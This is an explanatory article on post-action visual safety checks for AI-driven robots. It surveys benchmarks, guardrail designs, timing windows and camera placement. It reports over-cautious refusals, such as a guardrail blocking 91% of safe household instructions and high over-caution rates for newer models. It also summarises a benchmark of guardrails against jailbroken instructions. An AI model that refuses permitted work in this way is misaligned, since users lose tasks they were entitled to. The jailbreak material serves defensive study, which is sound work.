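# Visual safety checks after a robot has acted

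## What a post-action visual safety check is

A post-action visual safety check is a test that a robot system runs on its surroundings after the robot finishes an action. Cameras take images of the scene, an AI model checks them for anything that is now dangerous, and the system responds if it finds something. Most other safety measures for AI-driven robots apply earlier, before the instruction, plan or next movement is carried out.

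*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 97 simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a robot told to put a bottle on a shelf. The instruction and the plan are both harmless, but the robot sets the bottle down so near the front edge that it may fall. By the usual test the robot has still succeeded, because the bottle is on the shelf.

The robot in the example is an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated environment through a robot body. Some agents plan with a large language model (LLM) or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The planner chooses a step such as "pick up the bottle" and passes it to a separate motor skill. Others use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

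A guardrail is a separate module that inspects an agent's inputs, plans, actions or results and can block or correct them. A post-action check is a guardrail that inspects results. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) splits a guardrail into a monitoring layer, which evaluates, and an intervention layer, which acts on the evaluation. A VLM that spots the bottle but cannot stop or redirect the robot has only the monitoring layer. The paper also distinguishes action safety (physical limits and constraints), decision safety (whether the behaviour suits the situation) and conformity with what people want and expect. The bottle at the edge is mostly a matter of action safety. A stove left on after cooking breaks no physical limit of the arm, so it is a matter of decision safety, but one look at the kitchen afterwards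 could in principle reveal both problems.

Few studies test the whole sequence from image to response. Much of the evidence comes from related work on detectors that report whether a task failed, benchmarks that score safety in a simulator, and monitors that watch for hazards. For example, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues scores safety using object positions, contacts and speeds read directly from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do. The benchmark can therefore show that robots leave hazards behind, but not whether a VLM would notice them in a picture.

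### The loop

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe the general control loop of such a robot as a chain. The user's task, the stored context and the current observation feed an estimate of the world's state, then reasoning, then a plan, then an action. The action changes the physical environment, and the next observation returns to the start of the chain. In a VLA policy the middle links may not be visible from outside. Observations and actions exist in every design, so the check is easiest to write with those alone:

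o₁ → a₁ → o₂ → v₁ → r₁

Here o₁ is what the cameras show before the action, a₁ is the action, o₂ is what they show after it, v₁ is the verdict on the scene and r₁ is the response. For the bottle, o₁ shows an empty shelf, a₁ is placing the bottle, and o₂ shows the bottle at the edge. The robot carries on if v₁ is "safe" and takes a recovery action if v₁ is "dangerous". A recovery action is anything the robot does after an alarm to stop, reverse, contain or report the hazard.

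The next round then reads:

o₂ → a₂ → o₃ → v₂ → r₂

The observation o₂ appears in both lines. The picture taken after the robot placed the bottle is also the one taken before it reaches for the next item, so a check after one action is also a check before the next. If a₂ would slide a jar onto the same shelf, a verdict on o₂ can come in time to stop the jar from pushing the bottle off.

It also makes a post-action check harder to distinguish from pre-execution review (any safety check of an instruction, plan or action before the robot carries it out), since both may use the same image. Pre-execution review assesses whether a proposed action, a₂, is safe to carry out in the scene that o₂ shows. The post-action check needs no proposed action and assesses whether the scene is safe as it stands, even if the robot never moves again. This difference becomes important after the last action of a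 task, when there is no further action to review and so nothing prompts another look at the scene.

### When the check runs

In a check "after each action", an action has to mean a unit with a recognisable end, such as a grasp, a placement or the turn of a knob. Querying a VLM after every command to the arm would make little sense, since the policies in the simulations by Luo and colleagues send 15 commands a second. Agents that plan in language already work in such units, but a VLA policy needs an added rule for deciding when one has ended.

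A designer can run the check after each action, after each subtask (a group of actions with its own small goal), or once at the end of the task. For example, a robot putting away shopping might place a bottle on the shelf, put a jar beside it, and then close the cupboard.

- A check after each action can catch the bottle before the jar goes in. It also sees states that are odd only for a moment, such as a cupboard door standing open while the robot fetches the jar, and every such state is a chance for a false alarm.
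- A check after the subtask "fill the shelf" skips most of those passing states, but by then the robot has already worked next to a badly placed bottle.
- A check at the end of the task costs least. In this example it sees a closed door.

Existing classifications have no obvious category for a check between actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, many of them on software agents, and sorts them by when verification happens. Fifteen verify before execution, usually on a complete plan. Eight verify at runtime, which the survey defines as checking each action before the system executes it. Six verify post hoc, on the full record of a finished task, and the other nine have no defined moment. A check on o₂ examines a₁ after the fact, like post-hoc verification, but happens early enough to affect a₂, like runtime verification.

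Dantas and colleagues also note that post-hoc verification cannot prevent harm during execution. With a robot, however, the harm may come after execution. The bottle is still standing when the task ends, so a check at that point can save it.

Monitoring a robot while it moves is a separate task from checking the scene afterward. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsafe actions by household robots, includes a prompt that has a VLM watch video of a robot and answer either "Safe" or the time at which the action turns dangerous. Another prompt covers the distance between the robot's hand and its target, whether the hand is approaching or retreating, and whether it is slowing down. These questions apply only while the arm is moving. This kind of monitor might stop a collision that a post-action check could detect only afterward, from the broken glass. But if it switches off when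 the arm comes to rest, it will miss a bottle that tips over two seconds later.

### Reaching the goal and leaving the scene safe

Robot benchmarks usually define success by a condition on the end state, such as the object being on a plate or in a bin. Luo and colleagues keep that test for each task and add an independent one for safety. They call a run an unsafe success if it reaches the task goal but violates a safety condition. In their main example, a white bottle is resting on a coffee can, and the robot is told to move the can onto a plate. The bottle falls when the robot moves the can, but an ordinary goal checker still records a success because the can reaches the plate.

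For each run, let S be 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if it broke the safety condition and 0 otherwise. The safe success rate is the average of S × (1 − V), and the unsafe success rate is the average of S × V. They add up to the ordinary success rate, which doesn't show on its own how many successes were unsafe. Luo and colleagues point out that the violation rate (the average of V) is also hard to interpret alone, because a robot that rarely gets as far as placing the bottle will rarely place it badly.

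A final-state hazard is an unsafe condition that remains or emerges after the robot has nominally reached the goal. Examples include the bottle at the edge of the shelf and an orange that the robot drops onto a plate from too high, which passes the goal test when it touches the plate but then bounces or rolls away. Post-action checks are most useful when the harm has not yet happened. The coffee-can case is different because the bottle has already fallen before the can arrives. A check at that point could find the fallen bottle and perhaps limit a spill, but it could not prevent the fall.

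One could object, with some justification, that a badly placed bottle is simply a failed task, which a better definition of success would catch. In the real-robot experiments of *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), stacking a Rubik's cube on a block counts as a success only if the stack stays stable for the whole observation period after release, and fruit on the rim of a basket does not count as being in it. A similar criterion for a shelf task would catch the bottle.

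But criteria of this kind cover only the problems that the task's author foresaw with the object the task is about. The robot might set the bottle in the middle of the shelf and nudge a glass to the edge with its forearm, and no sensible definition of "the bottle is on the shelf" would include the glass's position. Conversely, a robot that never manages to pick up the bottle has failed at the task but may have left the kitchen perfectly safe.

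### The early history of the success question

Researchers first used vision models to judge whether a robot had reached its task goal. A model that does this is called a success detector, and two papers from 2022 and 2023 show how such detectors became part of robot control. The models in both papers are now outdated, but the papers' structure for using them is still recognisable.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used an LLM planner that chose among short skills such as picking up an object. Earlier planners of this type planned their steps assuming that every step would work. In *Inner Monologue*, the planner received text feedback after each skill, including whether the skill had succeeded. Over 120 runs in an office kitchen, the earlier system SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. The new planner completed 48.7% with success feedback from a learned visual classifier, and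 60.4% when a person also told it which objects were present. The gain was clearest when people deliberately interfered. On drawer tasks with interference, SayCan completed none, while the version with success feedback completed 44.4%.

According to the paper, when the detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot retries unnecessarily, and when it wrongly reports a success, the planner continues as if the action had worked. The paper mentions safety only as future work, suggesting that feedback modules could be added for the safety and ethics of proposed plans. It includes no safety check of the scene after the robot acts.

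A year later, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, put the question to a VLM in plain language. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo on clips that people had labelled, each paired with a question of the form "Did the robot successfully…?" followed by the task. For a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, they counted an attempt as a success if the model judged the first clip a failure and the last clip a success, which is already a comparison of o₁ with o₂.

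On familiar camera views, the VLM scored 94% to 96% balanced accuracy when judging gear insertions and 82% to 87% when judging removals. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Detectors built for each gear task did better, at 97% to 99%. When Du and colleagues switched to a camera behind the basket, some of these detectors fell almost to chance, while the VLM lost less than 10 points. The VLM was much weaker on unfamiliar tasks, reaching only 59% in a simulated household on tasks absent from its training.

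Success detection has improved a good deal since 2022, though the question it addresses is the same. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open VLM that takes an instruction, 10 frames of an attempt and, where available, final frames from extra cameras, and returns a probability of success. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out attempts, all by one model of robot. More accurate success detection does not necessarily make a safety check better, and might even make it worse. If the people labelling the videos mark every bottle on a shelf as a success, a detector trained on those labels will learn to approve a bottle at the edge.

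### The check among other guardrails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, offer a recent map of where guardrails intervene. Their taxonomy, from October 2026, covers 15 guardrails and has three stages:

- Perception-stage guardrails inspect the instruction and the camera view before planning begins.
- Planning-stage guardrails inspect the plan before the robot takes any action.
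- Control-stage guardrails inspect each low-level action immediately before the robot executes it. Only two of the 15, AgentSpec and RoboSafe, belong here.

Some of the guardrails work at more than one stage, but all three stages come before the robot executes a, the action the guardrails are supposed to make safe. The taxonomy has no stage for v₁.

A pre-execution guardrail can have much the same parts as a post-action check. In *HazardArena* (2026), a VLM judge receives the task, the instruction and the planned interaction, along with a camera image in the standard version, and returns a risk score and a decision. If the decision is "allow", the VLA policy's action goes through unchanged. If it is "refuse", a refusal action replaces it. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), a VLM uses a single image with depth, taken before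 the robot moves, to decide whether the robot should do the task at all and, if so, which hazards the arm must account for on the way. Either model could in principle receive a second image after the action, but the designs as described do not include that step.

Wang and colleagues collected defences against jailbreaks, which are instructions crafted to make a model do something harmful. The natural defence is to block such an instruction early, so the lack of a post-action stage in their collection does not prove that nobody checks afterwards. The wider survey by Liu and colleagues, which has 61 records of defences, describes a group of systems that watch for a robot that has entered a failure state or is about to. Two of them, AHA and Guardian, use a VLM. They are the closest existing systems to a post-action safety check, but they look for failures of manipulation, planning and execution.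 If a robot puts a bottle exactly where its instruction said, that may not count as a failure, even if the result is unsafe.

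## Why review before execution misses some hazards

A reviewer who checks an action or plan before execution must predict its result from the current scene (o₁), whereas a reviewer who checks afterwards can see the result (o₂). If the prediction is wrong in a way that affects safety, even a careful reviewer can approve an action that leaves a hazard behind.

Review before execution can miss a hazard in at least four ways. The reviewer may wrongly predict what an action will do, or a danger may not be visible until the robot acts. The robot may also move differently from the approved plan, and some effects appear only after it lets go of an object.

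### The reviewer mispredicts the effect

Suppose someone asks a robot to toast a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. The wrapper is in plain view, and the robot does what it planned. A reviewer that approves the plan has all the information it needs but fails to predict the fire.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAFEL, an evaluation framework. Son and colleagues wrote 942 household scenarios in a formal planning language, where each action has preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what is true after it). In one test, a language model received an openly harmful instruction, its context and the name of an action, and had to write the action's preconditions and effects, including the dangerous ones. The score is the share that matches a reference answer. OpenAI's o1 had the highest average of the 13 models, at 55.3 out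 of 100, and GPT-4o scored 54.1. Yet both models refused more than 96% of the harmful instructions when asked whether to accept them. Recognising a harmful request seems much easier for them than describing what an action will do.

In another test, the instructions were harmless but the situation contained a hidden risk, and the model had to write a complete safe plan. The best model, again o1, did this 44.75% of the time. It failed mostly by leaving out a necessary step, such as taking off the wrapper. About 12 percentage points came from grammar errors in the planning language, which have little to do with safety. These scores probably understate what the models know about fire. The models also worked from text alone, and all of them are now old.

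*SENTINEL* (2025), a formal safety evaluation that includes simulated household tasks, found that GPT-5's runs were safe much less often on long tasks than on short ones. When GPT-5 planned from text alone, 86.4% of its runs were safe on short tasks and 10.3% on long ones. With images, the figures were 87.8% and 41.4%. A longer run has more chances for something to go wrong, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 predicts the effect of each action less well. But a reviewer approving a whole long plan in advance faces the same accumulation of risks.

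### The danger is out of sight

A picture taken before the robot opens a cabinet can't show what is inside. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot has to put an apple on a plate. The plate is in a closed cabinet, and nobody can see that it is dirty until the robot opens the door.

IS-Bench has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. A VLM plans each task one step at a time, choosing from 18 skills such as "open" and "place on top", and receives new camera images after each step. Each risk has a safety condition tied to a risky step. For a pre-caution, the condition must hold before the robot takes that step. For a post-caution, the robot must satisfy it at some point afterwards, for example by turning the stove off after cooking. Post-cautions make up 75.8% of the risks.

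"Post-caution" describes when the robot must meet the condition, which may be long after someone could have foreseen the problem, so that figure doesn't measure the share of hazards that plan review can't detect. Any reviewer that reads "turn on the stove" can check whether the plan also turns it off. The dirty plate isn't visible in the first image, yet it counts as a *pre*-caution because the robot should clean it before putting the apple on it.

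Lu and colleagues report safety recall, the share of triggered safety conditions that the robot met. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 30.3% of the pre-cautions and 90.5% of the post-cautions. GPT-4o met 16.7% and 81.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 23.5% and 82.4%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often handle post-cautions by reasoning over the written list of its past actions, while pre-cautions depend more on looking closely at the scene. For example, if the list includes "turn on stove", the model doesn't need to see the flame to know that the stove is on.

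The conditions that apply after a risky step are the easier ones for these planners, but the planners still left roughly 10% to 18% of them unmet. A post-action check could look for these unmet conditions, though a good plan review might have caught them first.

Asking the models to list the risks before planning raised their scores on pre-cautions to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.8% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. Newer models seem to overlook less, judging by a different benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (2026). In its snapshot setting, 6.5% of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 4.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's were not cautious enough. These results can't be compared directly with safety recall, and newer models still can't see hazards behind a closed door.

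Revealing a hidden danger takes a new image, but the image doesn't have to go to a post-action check. A dirty plate in an open cabinet is harmless until the robot puts food on it, so a review of the next step, using the new image, is the more natural place to catch it. A post-action check fits better if opening the door leaves a jar leaning over the edge, because that hazard needs a response whether or not the robot has another step to take.

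### The movement differs from the plan

A reviewer might approve "move the pan to the counter", and the robot might then knock a salt shaker to the floor with the pan. The written plan was fine, but it didn't specify the arm's path. With a VLA policy, there may be no plan to review beyond the instruction.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured such problems on ordinary robot tasks. It added eight kinds of safety rule to two existing simulated benchmarks without changing their tasks or success tests. For example, the arm must not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons, objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 mm, and a carried object must not tilt more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

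On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies averaged above 90% success, but 18% to 28% of all their runs broke a rule. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of *successful* runs broke a rule, depending on the policy. A higher success rate did not mean more safe runs. Among five policies that faced the same kitchen starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%.

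Some of these violations are minor, such as a 5 mm nudge, which is rarely dangerous. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule. But the gap also appeared outside the simulator. In a small pilot on a real arm, in which people labelled videos for two of the eight kinds of problem, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

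An image taken afterwards would show only some of these hazards. In runs with excessive contact force, the force typically stayed above the limit for one to four control steps, or 200 milliseconds at most, so a later image would show nothing unless something broke. A cup the robot tilted on the way may be upright again when it reaches the table, though any spilled liquid would remain. Objects the robot pushed aside usually stayed displaced, so comparing o₁ and o₂ could reveal the change. The unsafe share that Fan and colleagues report is therefore higher than the share a post-action check could be expected to flag.

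### The effect appears after release

A bottle can look stable while the gripper holds it and tip over once the gripper opens, even if the robot followed the approved plan closely and the scene looked safe at the moment of release.

Luo and colleagues built 30 of their 97 simulated tasks around final-state hazards like this. After the robot reached the goal, they held it still and ran the simulation for five more seconds. They then checked how the object was supported, how far it was from the edge, how it was oriented, whether it was still moving and whether nearby objects had moved. They tested four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3), running each one 30 times per task. As before, a success counts as unsafe if the run breaks the safety condition.

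| Where the hazard arises | Tasks | Goal reached | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the starting scene | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 26.7% | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 51% |
| In the final state | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 84% |
| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 71% |

The final-state tasks account for 3,600 runs. The robot reached the goal in about 1,270 of them, and only about 200 of those successes were safe. In roughly 22% of the runs, the robot failed to reach the goal and also broke the safety condition. A check that runs only when the robot reports success would miss the hazards in these failed runs.

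The builders chose each task in the set because it has at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal, so the figure of 71% for all tasks is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary housework. The results show that current policies often take the unsafe way when there is one.

Because the automatic evaluators read the simulator's state, their results don't show whether a camera check would find the hazards, but there is some indirect evidence that the hazards are visible. Luo and colleagues asked people to label videos of 80 final-state runs as safe or unsafe. The evaluators flagged 97.1% of the runs that people called unsafe, and people agreed with 94.3% of the evaluators' unsafe verdicts. But these people watched the whole video and knew which safety condition to look for, so their task was easier than that of a VLM given two still images and a general question.

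### What gets past existing guardrails

A hazard can also get through simply because the guardrail fails to recognise a dangerous instruction. Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens with six pre-execution guardrails. They used 300 unsafe household instructions, which they disguised with five jailbreak methods, and 300 safe ones. The tasks ran in a simulator with GPT-4o as the planner. One of the guardrails was EMBGuard, which Choi, Kwon and colleagues (*EMBGUARD*, 2026) trained to judge whether a proposed action is risky in a given scene.

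The table shows some of the results. "Harm occurred" is the share of attacked runs in which the harmful outcome happened in the simulator.

| Guardrail | Harm occurred | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (text of the plan) | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (text of the plan) | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
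| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Every guardrail reduced harm, but RoboSafe, the strictest, also blocked 91% of safe instructions and cut the robot's completion rate on safe tasks from 64.8% to 11.3%. AgentSpec hardly interfered with safe tasks, but more than a third of the attacked runs still ended in harm.

Newer models have a milder version of the same problem. In *EmbodiSafety*, the rate of over-cautious responses in the snapshot setting was 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 49.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those lower rates would still mean a lot of unnecessary refusals from a household robot. This is one reason to split the work between a review that lets more actions through and a later check of the results. The split only helps with harm that the robot can still prevent or undo at the later check, so it doesn't help if the approved action has already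 broken something.

Blocking an action can also leave a hazard in place. Wang and colleagues point out that a guardrail that inspects each action just before execution may intervene after the robot has carried out part of the plan. If the robot has already turned on a burner when the guardrail rejects the next step, the burner stays on.

Adding images can make a safety check less effective. When Wang and colleagues gave EMBGuard the camera image along with the text of the plan, the rate of harm rose from 19.6% to 31.2%. It also rose with Llama Guard. The researchers suggest that this happens because the image mostly shows an ordinary home, which pushes the model towards a verdict of "safe". In this test the sign of danger was in the instruction, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a check that looks for danger in the scene. But such a check could have a similar problem, because a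 bottle near an edge is also a small detail in a picture of an ordinary kitchen.

### How much better prediction could remove

Two recent systems support part of the objection that these misses reflect weak reviewers and that a better reviewer would make the later check unnecessary.

EMBGuard receives an image and a single proposed action. Its training data include many pairs that differ in one respect. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe, and so is watering the same plant when there is no power strip. These pairs train the model to judge the action and scene together instead of flagging every power strip. Choi and colleagues report that on 329 real-world test cases, their small models are competitive with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raise far fewer false alarms.

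Judging one action at a time can miss hazards created by earlier actions. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. The burner is off in the first image, so each step looks harmless when a reviewer compares it with that image. The PlanGuard model receives the first image and the complete plan, so it can take the lit burner into account. Its larger version correctly judged 87.2% of 1,992 test plans, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. About half of the plans were unsafe, so guessing would be right around 50% of the time.

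Chen and colleagues also made a harder set of 100 plans. In the unsafe half, each step looks safe alone, but the order or combination of steps is dangerous. PlanGuard's accuracy fell to 67% on this set, compared with 56% when it judged the steps separately. EMBGuard reached 55% when given the full plan, though its designers never meant it for that use.

No robot carried out the plans behind these numbers, and the images are synthetic. Three AI judges labelled each plan by predicting whether it would cause harm, and experts then reviewed the labels for the test set. The labels therefore can't include any hazard that nobody could predict from the first image and the plan, so PlanGuard could score 100% and still miss the dirty plate, the salt shaker and the bottle that tips over after release.

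Better prediction could prevent most of the misses that come from mispredicted effects. The reviewer already has the facts needed to predict the napkin fire and the burning sandwich wrapper. PlanGuard's lead over larger general models suggests that training on such cases helps, although it scores only 67% on the harder set.

Looking again helps more than prediction when a danger is out of sight. A reviewer can guess that a plate might be dirty and require the robot to inspect it, but it can't require an inspection for everything that might be behind a door. Reviewing each step with a new image deals with many of these cases, but it doesn't cover hazards that the last step reveals.

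Deviations in movement are harder to prevent, since foreseeing a hazard doesn't ensure that the robot avoids it. In one condition, Luo and colleagues told the policies exactly which hazard was present or what precaution to take, about as good a warning as a perfect reviewer could give. On the final-state tasks, violations fell from 52.1% to 45.7% of runs, but safe successes also fell, from 5.6% to 4.3%, because the robots reached the goal less often. On the tasks with hazards during movement, violations rose from 67.9% to 77.9%.

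The planners in IS-Bench responded to explicit warnings very differently from the policies that Luo and colleagues tested. When Lu and colleagues gave the planners the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 91% of them. The results probably differ because IS-Bench provides "place on top" as a ready-made skill, so a planner that knows what to do can usually get it done, while the policies had to produce the movement themselves.

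A perfect reviewer could block the action instead of passing on a warning, or simulate the exact movement before approving it. Better training of the policy would also help. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, which raised its share of safe runs on one set of tabletop tasks from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. About one run in eleven was still unsafe, on tasks where the robot almost always reaches the goal.

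The outcome of a placement can depend on a few millimetres of position, on friction and on how the fingers open, and some of these are not settled until the robot lets go. This makes effects such as a bottle tipping over hard to foresee, although they are predictable in principle. Two of the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested, DreamZero and Cosmos3, build on models that predict how a scene will develop, yet about 71% of Cosmos3's successes were unsafe. That is weak evidence against prediction, since nobody used the predicted scenes to reject a placement. A reviewer can ask for a safety margin, such as 10 cm between the bottle and the edge of the shelf, but the system has to measure after the placement whether the robot kept to it.

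## Which images to take, and when

A camera can measure the gap between a bottle and the edge of a shelf only if it has a clear view of both after the gripper releases the bottle and before the bottle falls. A designer has to decide how many images the check uses, how long it waits and where to place the camera, and each of these choices will cause the check to miss some hazards.

### One image, a pair or a short video

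A single image taken after the action is enough to detect anything that looks wrong on its own, such as a bottle hanging over an edge. But if a glass stands near an edge, that image can't show whether the robot pushed it there or the owner keeps it there. The glass is dangerous either way, though the robot can only put it back if the system knows where it stood before.

An image from before the action supplies that information. But a before-and-after pair can't show whether the bottle is sliding now, because its position would differ anyway after the robot moved it. Detecting a slide requires at least two images taken after the gripper lets go.

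| Evidence | Movement | Contact | Displaced objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image after the action | Almost none | Only traces, such as broken glass | Where things are now |
| Before-and-after pair | The net change, but not the path or whether it continues | Traces, with new ones separable from old ones | Yes, if both images show the object |
| Short video | Yes, if frames are close enough together | Visible contact, but not its force | Yes, often with the cause |

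What a model can see in a video depends on which frames it receives. Chen's success detector, RoboJev, takes ten evenly spaced frames. Over a 60-second attempt, they would be almost seven seconds apart, and most would come from before the release. A contact lasting 200 milliseconds would probably fall between two of them. Luo and colleagues warn that even with complete videos, their human reviewers may have had trouble seeing brief contacts and small clearance violations.

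Comparisons of these options come from related tasks, and their results differ. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, and found it much less accurate with only the first and last frames than with the whole video. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a smaller VLM's judgements of success to train robot policies. Five evenly spaced frames led to better policies than the last frame alone or the full video, perhaps because long inputs make the judgement harder for the model. For questions about industrial scenes, *IndustryEQA* (2025) found that answers kept improving as the number of frames rose from 5 to 50, but by less and less.

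*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open VLMs on between 2 and 32 recent frames from robots moving around people and obstacles. No number of frames was best for every model. InternVL gave the most well-timed warnings with two frames, while Qwen classified scenes somewhat better with about 30 if it also received other sensor data.

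More frames seem to help when they cover the right moment and the model can use them. For a post-action check, most of the useful moments come after the gripper opens. A sensible design would therefore keep one image from before the action and take the rest in the seconds after release, though none of these studies tested this.

### How long to wait

The settling window is the time the system waits and watches after an action to catch delayed movement. The example below uses the five-second wait from the benchmark by Luo and colleagues.

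Suppose a bottle is sliding at a constant speed and has 20 mm to go before it tips off the shelf. The camera's view is 1 metre wide and 640 pixels across, so each pixel covers about 1.6 mm. The three bottles below look the same in an image taken at the start of the window.

| Sliding speed | Time until it falls | What the camera shows after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm per second | 2 seconds | A bottle on the floor |
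| 2 mm per second | 10 seconds | A standing bottle that has moved 10 mm, or about 6 pixels |
| 0.2 mm per second | 100 seconds | A standing bottle that has moved 1 mm, or less than a pixel |

Five seconds is too short for the slowest bottle, which passes the check and falls a minute and a half later. If the system waits until the end of the five seconds to look, the check comes too late for the fastest bottle. For a bottle moving at 2 mm per second, the wait works and leaves another five seconds to respond, but only if the check compares two images, because the last image alone shows a bottle standing on a shelf.

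The fast bottle is not a problem for a benchmark, which only has to record the fall. A robot that has to prevent the fall should check images throughout the window and raise an alarm as soon as something moves. The fast bottle moves 5 mm, or about three pixels, in the first half second. Simple frame comparison could detect that without waiting for a VLM, whose response time would add to the window.

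The window also has to start at the right time. Luo and colleagues start theirs when the simulator first registers success, but that can happen before an object has stopped moving, or even before the robot has put it down properly. On a real robot, it is better to start when the gripper opens, since a bottle can't slide freely while the fingers hold it.

Lu and colleagues' reference plans for IS-Bench have 2 to 15 steps, so a five-second window after each step would add 10 to 75 seconds to a task. Ending the window once nothing has moved for about a second, with five seconds as the upper limit, would save time but miss more objects that slide slowly.

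Some hazards develop too slowly to show up in any practical observation window. A towel beside a lit burner may take minutes to catch fire, and nothing in the scene needs to move before it does. The check has to detect the danger from the towel's position near the lit burner, without waiting for a change.

### When a later step hides the harm

In the dirty-plate scenario from IS-Bench, a robot could open the cabinet, put the apple on the stained plate and then wipe the stains away. An image taken at the end would show an apple on a clean plate, even though the apple has touched the dirt. Adding an image from before the task doesn't help, because the closed cabinet hides the stains.

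For a task of n steps, let Hₖ be 1 if the scene after step k shows a hazard and 0 if it doesn't. Checking only at the end gives Hₙ, while checking after every step gives the whole sequence. In the apple example, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, so checking only at the end misses the hazard after step 2.

A cupboard door open while the robot fetches a jar can produce the same sequence, but closing the door removes the hazard, whereas wiping the plate removes only the visible sign of one. A check during the task is therefore needed when the hazard could do harm before the task ends, or when a later step could hide the evidence of harm already done. One image at the end is enough for a drawer left open in an empty kitchen, because neither condition applies.

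The system could therefore check at selected steps rather than run a full check after every one. It could always check before the robot closes, covers or wipes something, and after it releases an object that could fall. In the shopping example, that means looking at the shelf before closing the cupboard. This approach depends on knowing in advance which steps matter, and a robot could knock a glass over with its elbow during a step that nobody marked for checking. If the harm could be serious and the robot's movements are unpredictable, checking after every step is the safer default.

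A check after the second step comes too late to keep the apple clean, but it can lead the robot to wash or discard the apple before anyone eats it. The system also has to store the result, since later images will look fine.

*SafeManip* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark, uses rules that cover the whole run. For example, after contamination the robot must not touch clean items until it has sanitised whatever needs it. *MANIGUARD* (2026) likewise produces a separate safety signal for each rule at each simulation step. Both read the simulator's state, so they show what a camera-based system would have to track, but not whether it could do so from images.

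Some evidence suggests that checking after each action helps catch ordinary task failures. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a VLM whether an action's preconditions hold before the robot acts and whether the intended effects hold afterwards. On five simulated tasks, average success was 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the later one and 41.5% with only the earlier one. The later check did better than the earlier one partly because the researchers deliberately made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and such failures show up only afterwards.

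### What blocks the view

The robot's own hand often blocks the camera's view. In one set of tasks in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), the most common cause of failure was the gripper hiding objects from the wrist camera. Retrying didn't help, because the system repeated the same detection prompts and missed the object again. A safety check that queries a VLM again about the same blocked image is likely to have the same problem.

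Extra cameras are the simplest remedy. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to detect failed robot actions from images taken before and after each action. Averaged over their test sets, accuracy was 72% with one view and 83% with several views supplied as separate images. When the researchers merged the views into one large image, accuracy was only 74%. These figures are for detecting failed tasks rather than hazards.

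Fixed cameras can also cover the area behind the robot, where its base might catch a chair leg while its own cameras face the shelf. IS-Bench provides five views of every scene, one from above and one from each side. Few homes have such cameras, so a household robot would have to turn round or move its own camera to see behind itself.

The system by Oloo and colleagues decides for itself when to take a second look:

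1. It puts the same yes-or-no question to the VLM in five different wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?"
2. If the answers agree, it asks whether the view is good enough to settle the question.
3. If the answers disagree or the view is poor, the VLM suggests a direction, such as "left", "closer" or "above". The robot moves and the process starts again, up to a set number of views.

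In 100 trials with a real mobile robot, this system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which also used a VLM to handle problems but didn't seek better views. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the second look may not account for the whole 12-point gap. The questions cover only the action's expected effects, so the check would miss a glass the robot accidentally nudged.

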